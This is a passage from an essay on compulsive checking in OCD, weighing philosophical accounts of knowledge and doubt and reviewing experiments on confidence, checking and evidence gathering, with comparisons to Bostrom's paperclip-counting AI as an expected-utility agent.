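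Taylor has shown that it is hard to explain how someone could know that the door is locked and obsess about it at the same time. This puzzle arises only for people who do know, since a patient who thinks the door is probably locked has "good or fair" insight under DSM-5 and can have doubts about it without contradiction. How many people both know and obsess is a question for psychologists.

### Can a question destroy knowledge?

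Some philosophers think that a compulsive checker who walks back to the door really doubts that it is locked. Steglich-Petersen and Varga count Juliette Vazard among them, along with Cochrane and Heaton. Cochrane and Heaton's *Intrusive uncertainty in Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* traces the doubt to an overactive internal error signal that people experience as uncertainty about what they have done.

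Vazard replies to Taylor that "what if?" covers two very different kinds of question. A person can idly wonder what would have happened if the dinosaurs had survived and still know that they died out. Unlike idle wondering, the question that makes someone turn the car around is about something they take to be both possible and dangerous. Anxiety keeps their attention on how they might be wrong and how bad that would be. Vazard thinks that by the time they are driving back, they seriously doubt that the door is locked and no longer know that it is. Such doubt differs from Friedman's suspended judgement because it comes in degrees and need not be neutral between the two answers.

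This is a plausible description of what a bad morning with OCD is like. As an argument, though, it depends heavily on the idea that a question strong enough to make someone act must be strong enough to destroy their knowledge. The visitor on the glass walkway is one reason to be wary of that idea. They grip the railing tightly, but they might also happily let their children walk across, which people don't do when they seriously doubt a floor. The arithmetic is another reason. With 10,000 at stake, a doubt of one in a thousand was enough to justify a second check of the door, and few people would call that serious doubt. People can go back to check at almost any level of confidence, so their confidence has to be measured separately.

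Kampa (2020), in *Obsessive–compulsive akrasia*, goes further than Vazard and argues that some people with OCD hold beliefs they think they should not hold. Akrasia is the philosophical term for acting against one's better judgement, as when someone smokes while thinking that they ought not to. Epistemic akrasia is believing something against one's better judgement. An akratic checker believes that the door is open, thinks that they should not believe it, and goes to look.

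This account is appealing because it explains both the behaviour and the embarrassment. Such people act as if the door were open because they believe it is, and they call themselves irrational because that belief violates their own standards. But this means they do not know that the door is locked. Noggle's electrician is also a problem for Kampa, because someone who believed that the door was open would normally be willing to say so. Kampa acknowledges that philosophers disagree about whether anyone can voluntarily believe what they think they should not, and claims only that some people with OCD do. This is probably the most the argument can support.

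### Doubt as a mistake in reasoning

Some clinicians would say the philosophers are too quick to treat the checker's doubt as ordinary doubt. Kieron O'Connor and Frederick Aardema developed inference-based therapy, which treats obsessional doubt as the product of faulty reasoning. According to a June 2026 post on icbt.online, a site run by proponents of the therapy, their 2012 manual for clinicians reserves the word "uncertainty" for cases where someone doesn't know because the full facts are unavailable. A person who has just watched the bolt slide across has the facts they need, but reasons past them to a story about how the door might still be open.

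Hubacher Haerle retells a standard example in which Amelia hears a strange noise while driving, concludes that she has run someone over, and spends hours looking for the victim. One diagnosis is that she has treated "possibly I hit someone" as a reason to believe "I hit someone". Another is that she has ignored a better explanation, such as a pothole, which becomes more likely as her search turns up nothing.

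If this is right, compulsive checkers have enough evidence to know that the door is locked, but have reasoned themselves into doubting it. That would explain why checking again helps them so little. It also gives a therapist something specific to work on.

The evidence is mixed. Hubacher Haerle cites work by Jacobsen and colleagues (2012) and Morein and colleagues (2019) that found no sign that people with OCD jump to conclusions more than others do. Bad reasoning about risk is also very common. Many people go from "I might not get cancer" to "surely I won't get cancer", which is as poor an inference as Amelia's, but they aren't sent to therapy for it. These points count against the idea that people with OCD generally form beliefs on too little evidence. They count less against O'Connor and Aardema's claim that people with OCD reason badly about their particular obsession when they have the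 relevant facts. Cochrane and Heaton also reject the inference-based account. The debate was still going in February 2026, when icbt.online's *The Doubt Illusion Blog* published a long reply, much of it about measurement, to Myers and Abramowitz's review of the approach.

These accounts may each be right about some patients. Hubacher Haerle thinks it unlikely that everyone with OCD shares a single form of irrationality, and it seems sensible to think that checkers' beliefs vary too. Some may know that the door is locked, some may lose that knowledge on the way back, and some may never have been confident. The claim that checkers "often know" could still be true, but neither the insight ratings nor the philosophical arguments establish it.

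### Checking what one already knows

Even if many compulsive checkers know that the door is locked, this sets them apart from Bostrom's AI only if knowing something removes the reason to check it, and in some well-known cases it doesn't.

In an example from the philosopher Jessica Brown (2008), a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides which kidney to remove. That afternoon, with the patient on the operating table, the surgeon stops to read the notes. A student asks a nurse whether the surgeon doesn't know which kidney it is. The nurse replies that of course the surgeon knows, but that it would be wrong to operate without checking because a mistake would be so serious. In a similar case from Friedman, the doctors know that they have to amputate the right arm, and the patient still hopes that they will look at the chart.

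Brown's cases are a problem for the view that people can take what they know as a starting point for further inquiry. On that view, the surgeon could apparently reason "it's the left kidney, so it's the left kidney" and operate without checking. Brian Weatherson, who defends a theory of this sort, writes in the chapter *Inquiry* that he once thought that either the people in such cases do not know or they should not be checking. He now considers neither reply very successful.

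Woodard argues that people can know something and reasonably double-check it at the same time. In Woodard's examples, Deming knows she locked the door but goes back to try it, just to be sure. Riley solves an equation in an exam, gets x = 15, and puts 15 back into the equation to confirm it. Sam remembers packing a bottle of hot sauce on Monday but looks in the bag on Thursday to avoid wondering about it on Saturday. Carla's team knows from light microscopy that blood platelets contain certain dense bodies, and looks for them again with an electron microscope.

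Woodard draws from these cases six things a person might want in addition to knowledge: certainty, knowing that they know, more confidence, a belief that will better survive new evidence, more justification, and protection against different kinds of error. Carla's two microscopes rely on different physical processes, as do the instruments in the paperclip factory.

It would be strange if checking destroyed knowledge. Alysha has studied hard, finishes an exam early and goes over her answers. Brad is less well prepared and runs out of time. Both know many of the answers. If checking destroyed knowledge, Alysha would stop knowing hers because she was careful, while Brad would still know his because he had no time to check.

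Friedman would answer that Alysha can't both know the answer and wonder what it is. Woodard agrees that "I know I bought the tickets, but I wonder whether I did" sounds wrong, but points out that "I know I bought the tickets, but I'm double-checking, just to be sure" sounds fine. Woodard says that inquiry requires some openness to being wrong, but that a person can be open in this way and still believe. In *The rational inquirer* (2025), Michele Palmira takes a position between the two, at least for people who disagree with an equally well-placed peer. Palmira holds that someone with a duty to double-check can't rationally keep their belief, but can keep their answer as a hypothesis.

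An expected-utility agent can decide whether to check without settling most of this debate. Nearly everyone who writes about knowledge allows that people can know things without being certain of them, because otherwise they would know almost nothing. Suppose the surgeon has one chance in 10,000 of misremembering the side, the time and trouble of looking at the notes counts as a loss of 1 unit, and removing the wrong kidney counts as a loss of ten million. If the notes are reliable, looking prevents an expected loss of about 1,000 units, so the surgeon should look despite knowing, in the ordinary sense, which kidney to remove.

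Hubacher Haerle reports a stricter rule from Kampa, that people should inquire into a possibility only if the evidence supports giving it at least a certain credence. This would rule out inquiry into many of the worries typical of OCD. But the rule has the same weakness as treating small probabilities as zero, because it leaves out the stakes. If the threshold were one in 1,000, the surgeon would not be allowed to check the notes.

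Some philosophers do think that whether a person knows something depends partly on the stakes. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath propose that a person knows something only if it is rational for them to act as if it is true. Woodard tests this with a traveller called LeBron, who believes that the train on platform A goes to Manhattan. Getting on the wrong train would be a small nuisance, and checking would be an even smaller one. If LeBron assumes that the train is the right one, checking is a waste of time, but in fact LeBron prefers to check. By Fantl and McGrath's principle, LeBron therefore doesn't know that the train goes to Manhattan. The surgeon wouldn't know either, and nor would many of the other people Woodard describes. Woodard accepts that if the principle is right, there may be fewer cases of people checking what they know than it first seems, but thinks that some would remain.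 Riley, for example, might want to put 15 back into the equation even on the assumption that 15 is correct.

The surgeon should read the notes whoever is right about the word "know". The rule for when a check is worth making doesn't depend on whether the checker knows the answer, and it applies to Bostrom's AI too. If the AI's doubt has fallen to one in a billion, it knows that it has made a million paperclips about as well as anyone knows anything, and it still has a reason to recount them. So it would be a mistake to say that the person at the door knows and the AI doesn't.

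Woodard defends double-checking but agrees that checking again eventually becomes irrational. In the door example, a tenth trip was pointless because so little doubt remained, and the agent had known for several trips that the door was locked. If a person with OCD is equally confident by the tenth trip, their behavior doesn't match their belief. But "I know it's locked" is too vague to show this mismatch, because the surgeon could say the same about the kidney.

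### Whether another check could succeed

One can also ask what the checker can reasonably expect from another check, rather than what they know about the door. *The Epistemic and Zetetic Irrationality of Incessant Checking in OCD*, a 2026 conference paper, describes a woman called Stella who worries that she caught HIV four months ago. She remembers using a condom. She has since had nine tests, all negative, and each has calmed her for a few days at most. She thinks that the laboratory may have made a mistake, that the virus may still be undetectable, or that someone may be sabotaging the tests.

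A tenth test can't do much to rule out sabotage, since anyone who had tampered with nine tests could tamper with another. Sabotage would be a common-cause error. Stella will never become certain by testing.

Hubacher Haerle has proposed a rule that applies to the compulsive checker, the success norm for inquiry. It says that people ought not to pursue a question at a time when the only rational view is that they will fail to achieve the aim of their inquiry. *The Rational and the Sane* (Hubacher Haerle, 2023) contains an early version and suggests that some people with OCD go wrong by inquiring with no grounds for thinking that it could improve their position at all. Falbo's *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused* defends a similar rule, which forbids inquiry when it is rational to be sure that it will bring no improvement.

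A test at a different laboratory might lower Stella's doubt from one in ten million to one in a hundred million. Falbo's rule would not forbid the test, because that is a tiny improvement. The success norm would forbid it if Stella's aim is certainty, since she can be sure that she will not reach it. But if she only aims to become slightly more confident, the success norm allows the test too. Whether the success norm forbids a check therefore depends on what the checker is trying to achieve, which an observer can't easily see and the checker may not be clear about.

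It also means that Bostrom's AI can keep checking without breaking either rule. The AI is trying to raise the probability of success rather than reach certainty, and it has reason to expect some improvement from each new kind of instrument. The rules would forbid only identical recounts, which were already useless to it. A rule that also forbade the new instruments would have to be based partly on the resources they use up.

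The 2026 paper distinguishes two kinds of failure in people. Stella may wrongly believe that the next test will settle the matter. The paper calls this failure epistemic, because she has a false belief about what testing can do for her. Or she may know that the next test will settle nothing and have it anyway. Her beliefs are then accurate, and the failure is in how she conducts her inquiry. The paper calls this failure "zetetic", from the Greek word for seeking.

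Standard insight ratings do not capture this difference. A patient could be clear that they do not have HIV, and so have good insight under DSM-5, while expecting the next test to end the worry for good. Another could understand that no test will end the worry and still be unsure whether they are infected. The two might well need different help, since explaining the limits of testing will not help someone who already understands them. Stella is an invented case, however, and it is an open question how many real patients are in each position.

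She may also get tested for the few days of calm that a negative result brings her. If so, she can reasonably expect the next test to calm her too, and neither rule applies, because she is no longer trying to find anything out.

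## What does repeated checking do to confidence and to action?

To find out whether people with OCD act against what they know, researchers have to record a person's confidence and actions at the same moment. Vaghi, Luyckx and colleagues (2017) did this in *Compulsivity Reveals a Novel Dissociation between Action and Confidence*, using a simple computer game with 24 people with OCD and 25 healthy controls. They looked for a confidence-action gap, a mismatch between how sure an agent is and what it does.

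### The bucket and the particle

Each player placed a "bucket" on the edge of a large circle on a screen, then rated from 1 to 100 their confidence that it would catch the next particle fired from the centre. A catch earned ten points and a miss lost ten, with up to £5 at stake over 300 particles. The particles scattered around one spot on the edge, but before each shot there was a one-in-eight chance that this spot would jump somewhere new. After a miss, the player had to judge whether the particle was a stray or the spot had moved.

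Vaghi and colleagues compared the players with a program that makes nearly the best possible use of the evidence. After each particle, the program shifts its estimate of the spot by a fraction α of the distance it missed by, where

α = Ω + (1 − Ω)(1 − υ).

Here Ω is the probability that the spot has just jumped, and υ is the program's confidence in its current estimate, on a scale from 0 to 1. If Ω is 0.05, the program shifts its estimate by about half of the miss when υ is 0.5, but by only about a seventh when υ is 0.9. A confident player should therefore usually move the bucket only a little.

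Psychologists can work out the same fraction for people, and they call it the learning rate. It averaged 0.52 in the patients and 0.31 in the controls. If a particle landed ten degrees from the bucket, a typical patient would move the bucket about five degrees towards it and a typical control about three. A few patients followed only the last particle.

The patients' confidence ratings, however, fell after the spot jumped and rose again as particles accumulated, just as the controls' ratings did and much as the program's confidence did. Vaghi and colleagues measured how well a change in confidence predicted a movement of the bucket. The coefficient was 0.12 for the controls and 0.05 for the patients, and it was lower in patients with more severe symptoms (a correlation of −0.43). That correlation is very imprecise because it comes from only 24 patients. Its 95% confidence interval runs from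 about −0.71 to −0.03.

This result is the closest laboratory match to the person who says the door is locked but goes back to check anyway. The players rated their confidence seconds after placing the bucket and before seeing the result, rather than in calm reflection later at a clinic. Their ratings showed that they had taken in the evidence, but they made little use of it in their next move. Vaghi and colleagues suggest that beliefs influence confidence and action separately, so one can go wrong without the other.

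But nobody in the game checked anything. Moving the bucket gave the players no information, because they saw where every particle landed wherever they put it. They had no finished task to verify and no burglar or fire to worry about. The extra movement was also nearly harmless, unlike a tenth trip to check the front door. As long as the spot doesn't move, a player who always moves the bucket by 0.52 of the miss should catch about 80% of the particles, and one who always moves it by 0.31 should catch about 83%.

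The confidence result is also limited because Vaghi and colleagues rescaled each player's ratings around that player's own average to compare the groups. The rescaled ratings show when someone became more or less sure, but not how sure they were overall. If a patient had rated every shot 20 points lower than a control did, their two curves would have been identical.

### Later attempts to find the gap

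Seow and Gillan (2020), in *Transdiagnostic Phenotyping Reveals a Host of Metacognitive Deficits Implicated in Compulsivity*, put the game online and analysed results from 437 people from the general population, who also filled in nine psychiatric questionnaires. They replicated the relation with severity, finding that the link between confidence and action was about 15% weaker for each additional standard deviation on the OCD questionnaire.

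All nine questionnaires, not just the one for OCD, showed a tendency towards a weaker link. The tendency was statistically reliable for six, including those for depression, alcohol addiction and eating disorders. But when Seow and Gillan regrouped the answers into three broader dimensions, only "compulsive behaviour and intrusive thought" was associated with a weaker link.

They did not replicate the excess movement. People who scored high on the compulsive dimension moved the bucket about as much as anyone else, but their confidence was higher overall, by nearly seven points out of 100 for each standard deviation on that dimension. Their confidence also responded less to surprising particles, to uncertainty about the spot and to whether they had caught the last particle.

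Both studies found a weak link between confidence and action, but for opposite reasons. In Vaghi's patients, confidence followed the evidence but actions did not, while the reverse was true of the compulsive people studied online. A weak link therefore does not by itself show that a person is failing to act on what they know, since someone with inflated confidence may do well to ignore it.

Seow and Gillan suspect that demographic differences explain part of the disagreement, because some modest links between compulsivity and excess movement appeared when they stopped controlling for age, gender and IQ. They also found that anxiety and depression were associated with lower confidence. Since many people with OCD are anxious or depressed, lower confidence from those symptoms could hide any inflated confidence in a group of patients. Testing this would require a sample with diagnoses, which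 their online sample lacked.

Marzuki, Vaghi and colleagues (2022) gave the game to 27 adolescents with OCD and 46 without, in *Atypical action updating in a dynamic environment associated with adolescent obsessive–compulsive disorder*. The patients again moved the bucket too much, mainly after small misses, but the link between their confidence and actions was about as strong as in the controls.

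| Group | Average learning rate | Confidence-action link |
|---|---|---|
| Adults with OCD (Vaghi and colleagues) | 0.52 | 0.05 |
| Adult controls | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Adolescents with OCD (Marzuki and colleagues) | 0.90 | 0.044 |
| Adolescent controls | 0.61 | 0.053 |

The link was about as weak in the healthy adolescents as in the adult patients. Marzuki and colleagues suggest that people may still be learning to use their confidence at that age, which would make it hard to detect any further weakness in adolescents with OCD. Alternatively, the gap may develop only after years of OCD.

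Boldt, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting, only partially attributable to overconfidence*, used a task more like checking, because a reminder, like a check, protects against one's own lapses. They asked 600 people online to remember where to drag certain circles. Participants could rely on memory for ten points a circle or set reminders for fewer points. More compulsive people were overconfident and set fewer reminders, but they relied on their confidence as much as anyone else when deciding whether to set them. Boldt and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may have been too small to detect a weaker link between confidence and reminder setting. They also mention another small study, of patients, that did not find one.

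An unreliable game could produce conflicting results like these. In *Consistency within change* (2024), Loosen, Seow and Hauser had 219 people play it twice, nearly three months apart on average. Confidence ratings were mostly stable, but measures that compare a player with the ideal program were less stable, and the researchers advise caution with those measures. Vaghi's link between confidence and action uses only the ratings and the bucket's movements, so the warning does not apply directly to it. Still, the evidence that adults with OCD ignore accurate confidence comes mainly from one group of 24 people.

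### Patients who feel less sure

There is much more evidence that people with OCD have low confidence. Hoven, Lebreton and colleagues (2019), in *Abnormalities of confidence in psychiatry*, found 23 studies of confidence in OCD patients, most of them about memory. In one of the earliest, from 1993, patients remembered as well as healthy people but trusted their memories less. By the review's count, sixteen studies found lower confidence in at least some conditions, and seven found no difference. One of the seven is Vaghi's, where the rescaling would have hidden any difference in overall confidence.

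The other null results are harder to explain away. Context seems to matter, since two of the sixteen studies found reduced confidence specifically when patients felt highly responsible for the outcome. A patient might trust their memory of a shopping list but not their memory of turning off the gas. In two other studies the patients also remembered less, so some of their distrust may have been justified. *Memory Functions in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder*, a more recent review, also reports some evidence that people who check a lot have poorer working memory, although it describes the relation as correlational.

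*The metacognitive paradox of OCD* (Loosen, Zaboski and colleagues, 2025) shows how low confidence could coexist with Vaghi's result. In the study, 29 patients and 29 controls played a game in which they had to work out which colour or shape earned a reward, and the rule changed without warning. The groups were equally accurate, but at the middle level of difficulty the patients' confidence averaged 63 out of 100 and the controls' averaged 73. Yet the patients' confidence rose and fell more like an ideal reasoner's than the controls' did. A person can therefore be too unsure overall and still respond well to each new piece of evidence. If Vaghi's patients were like this, the rescaled ratings would have shown their good responses to evidence but hidden their low overall confidence.

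Unlike these games, the picture test in *Excessive Checking in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* (Biria, Banca and colleagues, 2023) let players check their work. The 31 patients and 29 healthy volunteers saw two drawings of the same object, one after the other, and judged whether the drawings were identical. The second differed from the first by at most 5% in size or angle. Players could look again as often as they liked before answering, and then rated their confidence on a four-point scale. They never learned whether they were right.

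| | People with OCD | Healthy volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Average checking rate | 48.2 | 26.2 |
| Correct answers | 82.0% | 80.3% |
| Average confidence (1 to 4) | 3.08 | 3.27 |
| Correlation of checking with accuracy | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of checking with confidence | −0.57 | 0.02 |

The patients checked far more often than the volunteers and were slightly more accurate, but the difference in accuracy could easily be chance. Among the volunteers, those who checked more gave more correct answers. Among the patients, those who checked more were less confident, and the correlation between checking and accuracy (0.29 in 31 people) was not statistically reliable. Biria and colleagues therefore call the patients' checking dysfunctional. That may be a little strong, because a correlation of this size in so few people is compatible with some real benefit. Only seven of the patients had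 mainly checking symptoms, and they checked no more than the rest.

Even so, these patients seem unlike the ones in Vaghi's game. They were less sure of their answers and looked again, as unsure people normally do. Their problem, if they had one, was too little confidence for how well they were doing. But the correlation does not show whether feeling unsure leads people to look more often or results from it.

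### How checking lowers confidence

In 2003 the psychologists Marcel van den Hout and Merel Kindt tested the second possibility in three experiments on people without OCD, with 39, 40 and 40 participants. Some volunteers repeatedly checked the gas rings on a virtual stove, and others did not. Both groups recalled the last check about equally well, but the repeated checkers were much less certain of their memory. According to *What Checkers Actually Check*, a later eye-tracking study, repeated checking also made the memories less vivid and less detailed.

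*The Paradoxical Effect of Repeated Body Checking on Subjective Uncertainty* (Ben Zaken Linn, Kalanthroff and Weinbach, 2024) reports a version of the repeated-checking experiment with 77 women without eating disorders. Each woman inspected six parts of her body in a mirror for nine seconds each, then said which part she had inspected last and how certain she was, from 0 to 100. Half the women then spent seven and a half minutes making 48 more checks of the same body parts, while the other half spent the same time making 48 checks of a toy truck. Finally, all the women inspected the six body parts once more and answered the same two questions.

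About 95% of answers about the last body part checked were correct, and neither group's accuracy changed reliably. Certainty dropped only in the women who had repeatedly checked their bodies. Fatigue or boredom can't easily explain this, because checking the truck took just as long. A more natural explanation is that after eight looks at the same wrist, the memory of the latest look is harder to tell from memories of the others, even for someone who can still say correctly what they looked at last.

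Other researchers have found the same loss of confidence with real objects, and with people who only went over the checks in their minds. Hoven and colleagues report that it also occurs in patients with OCD. They also describe an experiment in which Cuttler and colleagues (2013) undermined people's confidence in their memory, which led them to feel more doubt and stronger urges to check. Together the experiments suggest a loop in which checking lowers confidence and low confidence prompts more checking.

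A 2019 meta-analysis by van den Hout and colleagues pooled the experiments, and Ben Zaken Linn and colleagues cite it as evidence that repeated checking reduces certainty. It is less clear whether accuracy stays intact. *Joint contributions of metacognition and self-beliefs to uncertainty-guided checking behavior* (Baptista, Maheu and colleagues, 2021) cites a meta-analysis in which repeated checking made memory less accurate as well as less confident. The individual experiments may have been too small, or their questions too easy, to detect a modest loss. When 95% of answers are right, there is little room for improvement, and a slight decline is easy to miss.

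Baptista and colleagues also found that checking was sometimes associated with worse judgements. They asked 28 healthy people whether a cloud of dots was drifting left or right, and let them replay the display before answering. People replayed the harder displays more often, but at any given level of difficulty they were less accurate after replaying. This may be partly because each replay showed a new arrangement of dots. Participants also chose when to replay, and may have done so when they had not been paying attention the first time.

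### A reason for every trip

For the ideal agent in the door example, each clear check cut the residual doubt about tenfold, assuming the agent still trusted the result when it got back to the car.

Suppose instead that the person trusts their memory only partly. If they fully trusted the memory of having just found the door locked, they would put the chance of its being open at about 0.001. If they gave the memory no weight, they would put it back at 0.01, where they started. Let w be how far they trust it. Their doubt at the car is then

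w × 0.001 + (1 − w) × 0.01.

Here, w falls as the checks accumulate and become harder to tell apart. The values of w below are invented, but everything else is the same as in the lower-stakes door example, with a possible loss of 10,000 and a cost of 1 per trip.

| Checks so far | Trust in the memory (w) | Doubt at the car | Value of the next check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.0019 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.0055 | 50 |
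| 10 | 0.2 | 0.0082 | 74 |

In the person's own judgment, every one of these trips back to the door is worth making. The reason to go back even gets stronger each time, although the door has passed every check. An agent with a perfect memory would by now put the chance that the door is open at about one in a trillion, assuming no single fault, such as a rotten socket, could mislead all the checks at once.

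The problem appears when we compare whole policies. Someone who always stops after two checks loses 2 to the trips and still has an expected loss of about 1. Someone who goes back whenever the next check seems worth the trip never stops, and all those further trips can save them at most that remaining 1. A person choosing between these policies at breakfast should choose to stop after two checks. But by the time they reach the car, they no longer have the trust in their memory that made two checks seem enough, and going back to regain that trust reduces it further.

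Real people may not follow this arithmetic. The experiments measured ratings of certainty, which are not probabilities, and the participants checked because an experimenter told them to. Memories also blur only after several checks, and most people leave before then, so memory distrust explains why a bout of checking continues better than it explains why one begins.

### Low confidence and ignored confidence

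The person in this example goes back because they are unsure, and would have no reason to if they trusted their memory again. But a person who checks in the way that Vaghi's patients moved the bucket would already have taken in the evidence that the door is locked. More evidence, or a better memory of it, might make them surer without changing what they do.

"The human checker" therefore covers at least two patterns, low confidence and ignored confidence. Both could occur in the same person, who might go back the second time despite feeling confident but have little confidence by the tenth. The experiments don't show how common each pattern is when people check a real front door, because Vaghi's players had nothing to check and Biria's players rated their confidence only after they had finished looking. To tell the patterns apart, researchers would have to ask people how sure they are just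 as they turn back.

This difference affects the comparison with Bostrom's AI. Checkers with low confidence behave much like an expected-utility agent with an unreliable memory, and the claim that compulsive checkers know the door is locked may be false of them. That claim is much more plausible for people who ignore their confidence, but their checking is harder to explain as the result of a calculation about the door.

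## Is the extra checking in OCD always a mistake?

Gathering more evidence than others do can be reasonable for people with OCD, just as it can be for an expected-utility agent. How much is too much depends on how hard the evidence is to get and how serious a mistake would be. In at least one experiment, the patients' extra caution improved their results.

### Twenty-five cards

Hauser, Moutoussis and colleagues (2017), in *Increased decision thresholds enhance information gathering performance in juvenile Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)*, gave a card game to 16 adolescents with OCD and 16 without. In each game, players turned over as many of 25 face-down cards as they liked, then said which of two colours was in the majority. In the first ten games, a right answer won 100 points and a wrong one lost 100, however many cards the player had turned over. In the next ten, a right answer won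 250 points minus 10 for every card turned over, and a wrong one still lost 100.

The patients turned over 13.4 cards a game on average and the controls 9.9. The patients also won more points, 1,929 against 1,406.

| | Patients | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Cards per game, free games | 18.1 | 12.9 |
| Cards per game, costly games | 8.8 | 6.8 |
| Points, free games | 825 | 662 |
| Points, costly games | 1,104 | 744 |

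In the free games, the answer is certain once 13 cards of one colour are showing, so a player who always waits for that wins 1,000 points. Waiting is the best strategy under Good's theorem about free evidence. By that standard, both groups stopped too soon, and the controls stopped sooner. The patients' score corresponds to about nine right answers in ten and the controls' to about eight, though a difference of that size could be due to chance.

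Waiting for certainty is a bad policy in the games where each card turned over reduces the prize. A player who does this can win at most 120 points a game, and one who turns over all 25 cards wins nothing. Considering only the next card, a player who is 90% sure after eight cards should turn over a ninth only if they expect it to make them about 93.5% sure. A machine whose goal was to win points would be making a mistake if it kept turning over cards until it was certain.

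The patients turned over half as many cards when cards became costly, and these were the games in which they clearly beat the controls. Some of that advantage was luck, because everyone saw the same prearranged sequences, in which players who answered after about five cards were especially likely to be wrong. When Hauser and colleagues ran simulations with shuffled sequences, the simulated patients still won more, but mainly in the games where cards were free.

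Players also saved no time by answering quickly, because a waiting period after each game roughly evened out its total length. In daily life, extra checking takes time and can make a person late for work.

### Why people stop when cards are free

The controls' behaviour in the free games needs explaining as much as the patients' does, because an ideal player has no reason to stop at 13 cards with the answer still in doubt. Hauser and colleagues explained this early stopping with a model in which players find turning over a card unpleasant, for example because it makes them bored or impatient, even when it loses them no points.

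At each stage, the model compares the values of naming one colour, naming the other and turning over another card. The value of naming a colour depends on the points at stake and the probability of being right. The value of turning over another card is the average value of the positions it could lead to, minus a felt penalty. That penalty starts near zero and rises along an S-shaped curve. In the free games, it reached the midpoint of its rise at about the 16th card for controls and the 22nd for patients.

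These values determine a decision threshold, which is how far ahead one colour must be before answering is worth more than continuing in the model. The threshold falls as the felt cost rises. It stayed high for longer in the patients, so they waited for stronger evidence. Both groups nearly always named the colour that was ahead when they answered, so the patients do not seem to have misread the cards. On this account, they just took longer to tire of looking.

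But nobody asked the players how they felt. The model uses when they stopped to estimate how much they minded looking, which matters only relative to the points, as with the trips to the door. A player who minds looking less may therefore behave much like one who minds errors more. Adding a separate parameter for how much a wrong answer mattered did not improve the model.

Sixteen patients is also a small group, and nine of them were on medication. The 95% confidence interval for their lead in total points runs from 231 to 813. An earlier study of adults by Chamberlain and colleagues used the same task and found no reliable difference in the number of cards turned over.

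How the game relates to compulsions is less clear. The patients who turned over more cards described themselves as more indecisive (a correlation of 0.58), but they did not have reliably more severe OCD, and the correlation with the severity of their compulsions was −0.04. The group was small enough that a moderate correlation could have been missed. Still, the game may measure indecisiveness, which could be related to compulsive checking without being the same thing. The players were also gathering evidence before a decision, whereas someone who goes back to check the door is verifying something they have already done.

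*Increased decision thresholds trigger extended information gathering across the compulsivity spectrum* (Hauser, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2017), the companion study, avoids the problems of medication and other disorders by testing 40 young adults with no psychiatric diagnosis. Half scored high on a questionnaire about obsessions and compulsions and half scored low, and the groups were alike in anxiety and depression. In the free games, the high scorers turned over about five more cards and won about 170 more points. In the costly games, both groups turned over fewer cards and did not reliably differ. Hauser and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that compulsive people are simply rigid.

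There was no waiting period this time, so slow play reduced the points a player could win per minute. The high scorers won no more points per minute than the low scorers in the free games, and fewer in the costly ones. So the extra looking was an advantage for winning points, but not for winning them quickly.

### Impatience or weak evidence?

Three of the researchers behind the 2017 studies have since found evidence against their explanation. *Indecision and recency-weighted evidence integration in non-clinical and clinical settings* (del Río, Trudel and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,237 people who played a free version of the game on a phone app. People with more obsessive-compulsive symptoms looked at more of the hidden items before answering, but the correlation was only 0.04, so symptoms accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation. The analysis excluded anyone who averaged more than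 23 of the 25 items, which may have removed some of the most compulsive players.

del Río and colleagues then tried to predict, after each item, whether the player would answer or continue. They used the number of items seen so far, the lead that one kind had before the latest item, and the change in that lead. If yellow is ahead by four to two and the next item is also yellow, the earlier lead is two and the change is one. Most people gave the change extra weight, although every item they had uncovered stayed on the screen.

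People with more symptoms gave less weight to the change and, to a smaller extent, to the earlier lead. But the number of items already seen increased their tendency to answer about as much as it did for anyone else. If their impatience came later, this effect should have been weaker.

A laboratory study of 105 people, 29 of them with OCD, gave a similar result. People with more symptoms again reacted less to the latest evidence, and their brain recordings showed a weaker trace of it. But they did not wait for more evidence before answering than people with fewer symptoms did. In this version the evidence arrived automatically and ran out after a limited number of draws, which may have left too little room for a difference. The comparison between patients with OCD and matched controls was also weaker, and only just reached significance in a one-sided test.

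Whether the extra looking is a mistake depends partly on its cause. Becoming impatient later than most people is an unusual preference, but it isn't irrational. Responding too little to evidence seems like bad reasoning when the evidence is informative, but the order in which the items appear carries no information, so an ideal player would give the latest one no special weight. People with more symptoms gave it less weight than others did, and so partly avoided a common bias. In the app study only, they also responded less to the earlier lead, which is harder to defend.

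### Patients who gather less

Other patients have gathered less evidence than controls. Ganesh, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating levels of uncertainty in a decision-making task for obsessive compulsive disorder*, tested 65 patients and 45 controls on the beads task, in which a player draws beads from a hidden jar and decides which jar it is. In the easier version, where the beads were 85% one colour and 15% another, the patients drew a median of 8 beads before deciding and the controls drew 10. In a harder version with three jars, the medians were 21 and 23, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

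Ganesh and colleagues describe the patients' choices in the easier version as impulsive, which seems doubtful. If the second jar has the proportions reversed, as is usual in this task, the odds after seven blue beads and one red are more than 30,000 to one in favour of the mostly blue jar, so stopping there is not hasty. The patients rated their certainty at a median of 80 out of 100, against 95 for the controls. They stopped despite feeling less sure than the controls, which is the opposite of what one would expect from someone with an unusually high threshold.

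The difference in draws was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Every patient was taking medication, and everyone played each version only once. The researchers had told the players that their time and the number of beads they drew would be recorded, because most people in a pilot had drawn the maximum. Knowing this may have made the patients hurry.

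In *Active information sampling in health and disease*, a review of the wider literature, Attaallah, Petitet and Husain (2025) conclude that OCD frequently goes with gathering more information, but they list five studies as exceptions, some of which found that patients gathered less. Researchers also disagree about how to classify studies. Hauser and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Voon and colleagues as support for extra information gathering in OCD, while Ganesh and colleagues cite it as evidence of impulsive decisions.

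The review also undermines the use of healthy people as a standard of rationality. They often gather less information than is ideal when the penalty for gathering it is small, and more than is ideal when the penalty is large. Attaallah and colleagues note that stopping early can be sensible for someone who wants the most reward per minute or finds the task tiring. Patients who gather more than healthy people may therefore be nearer the ideal or further from it, depending on the task.

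### Could compulsive checking be a preference?

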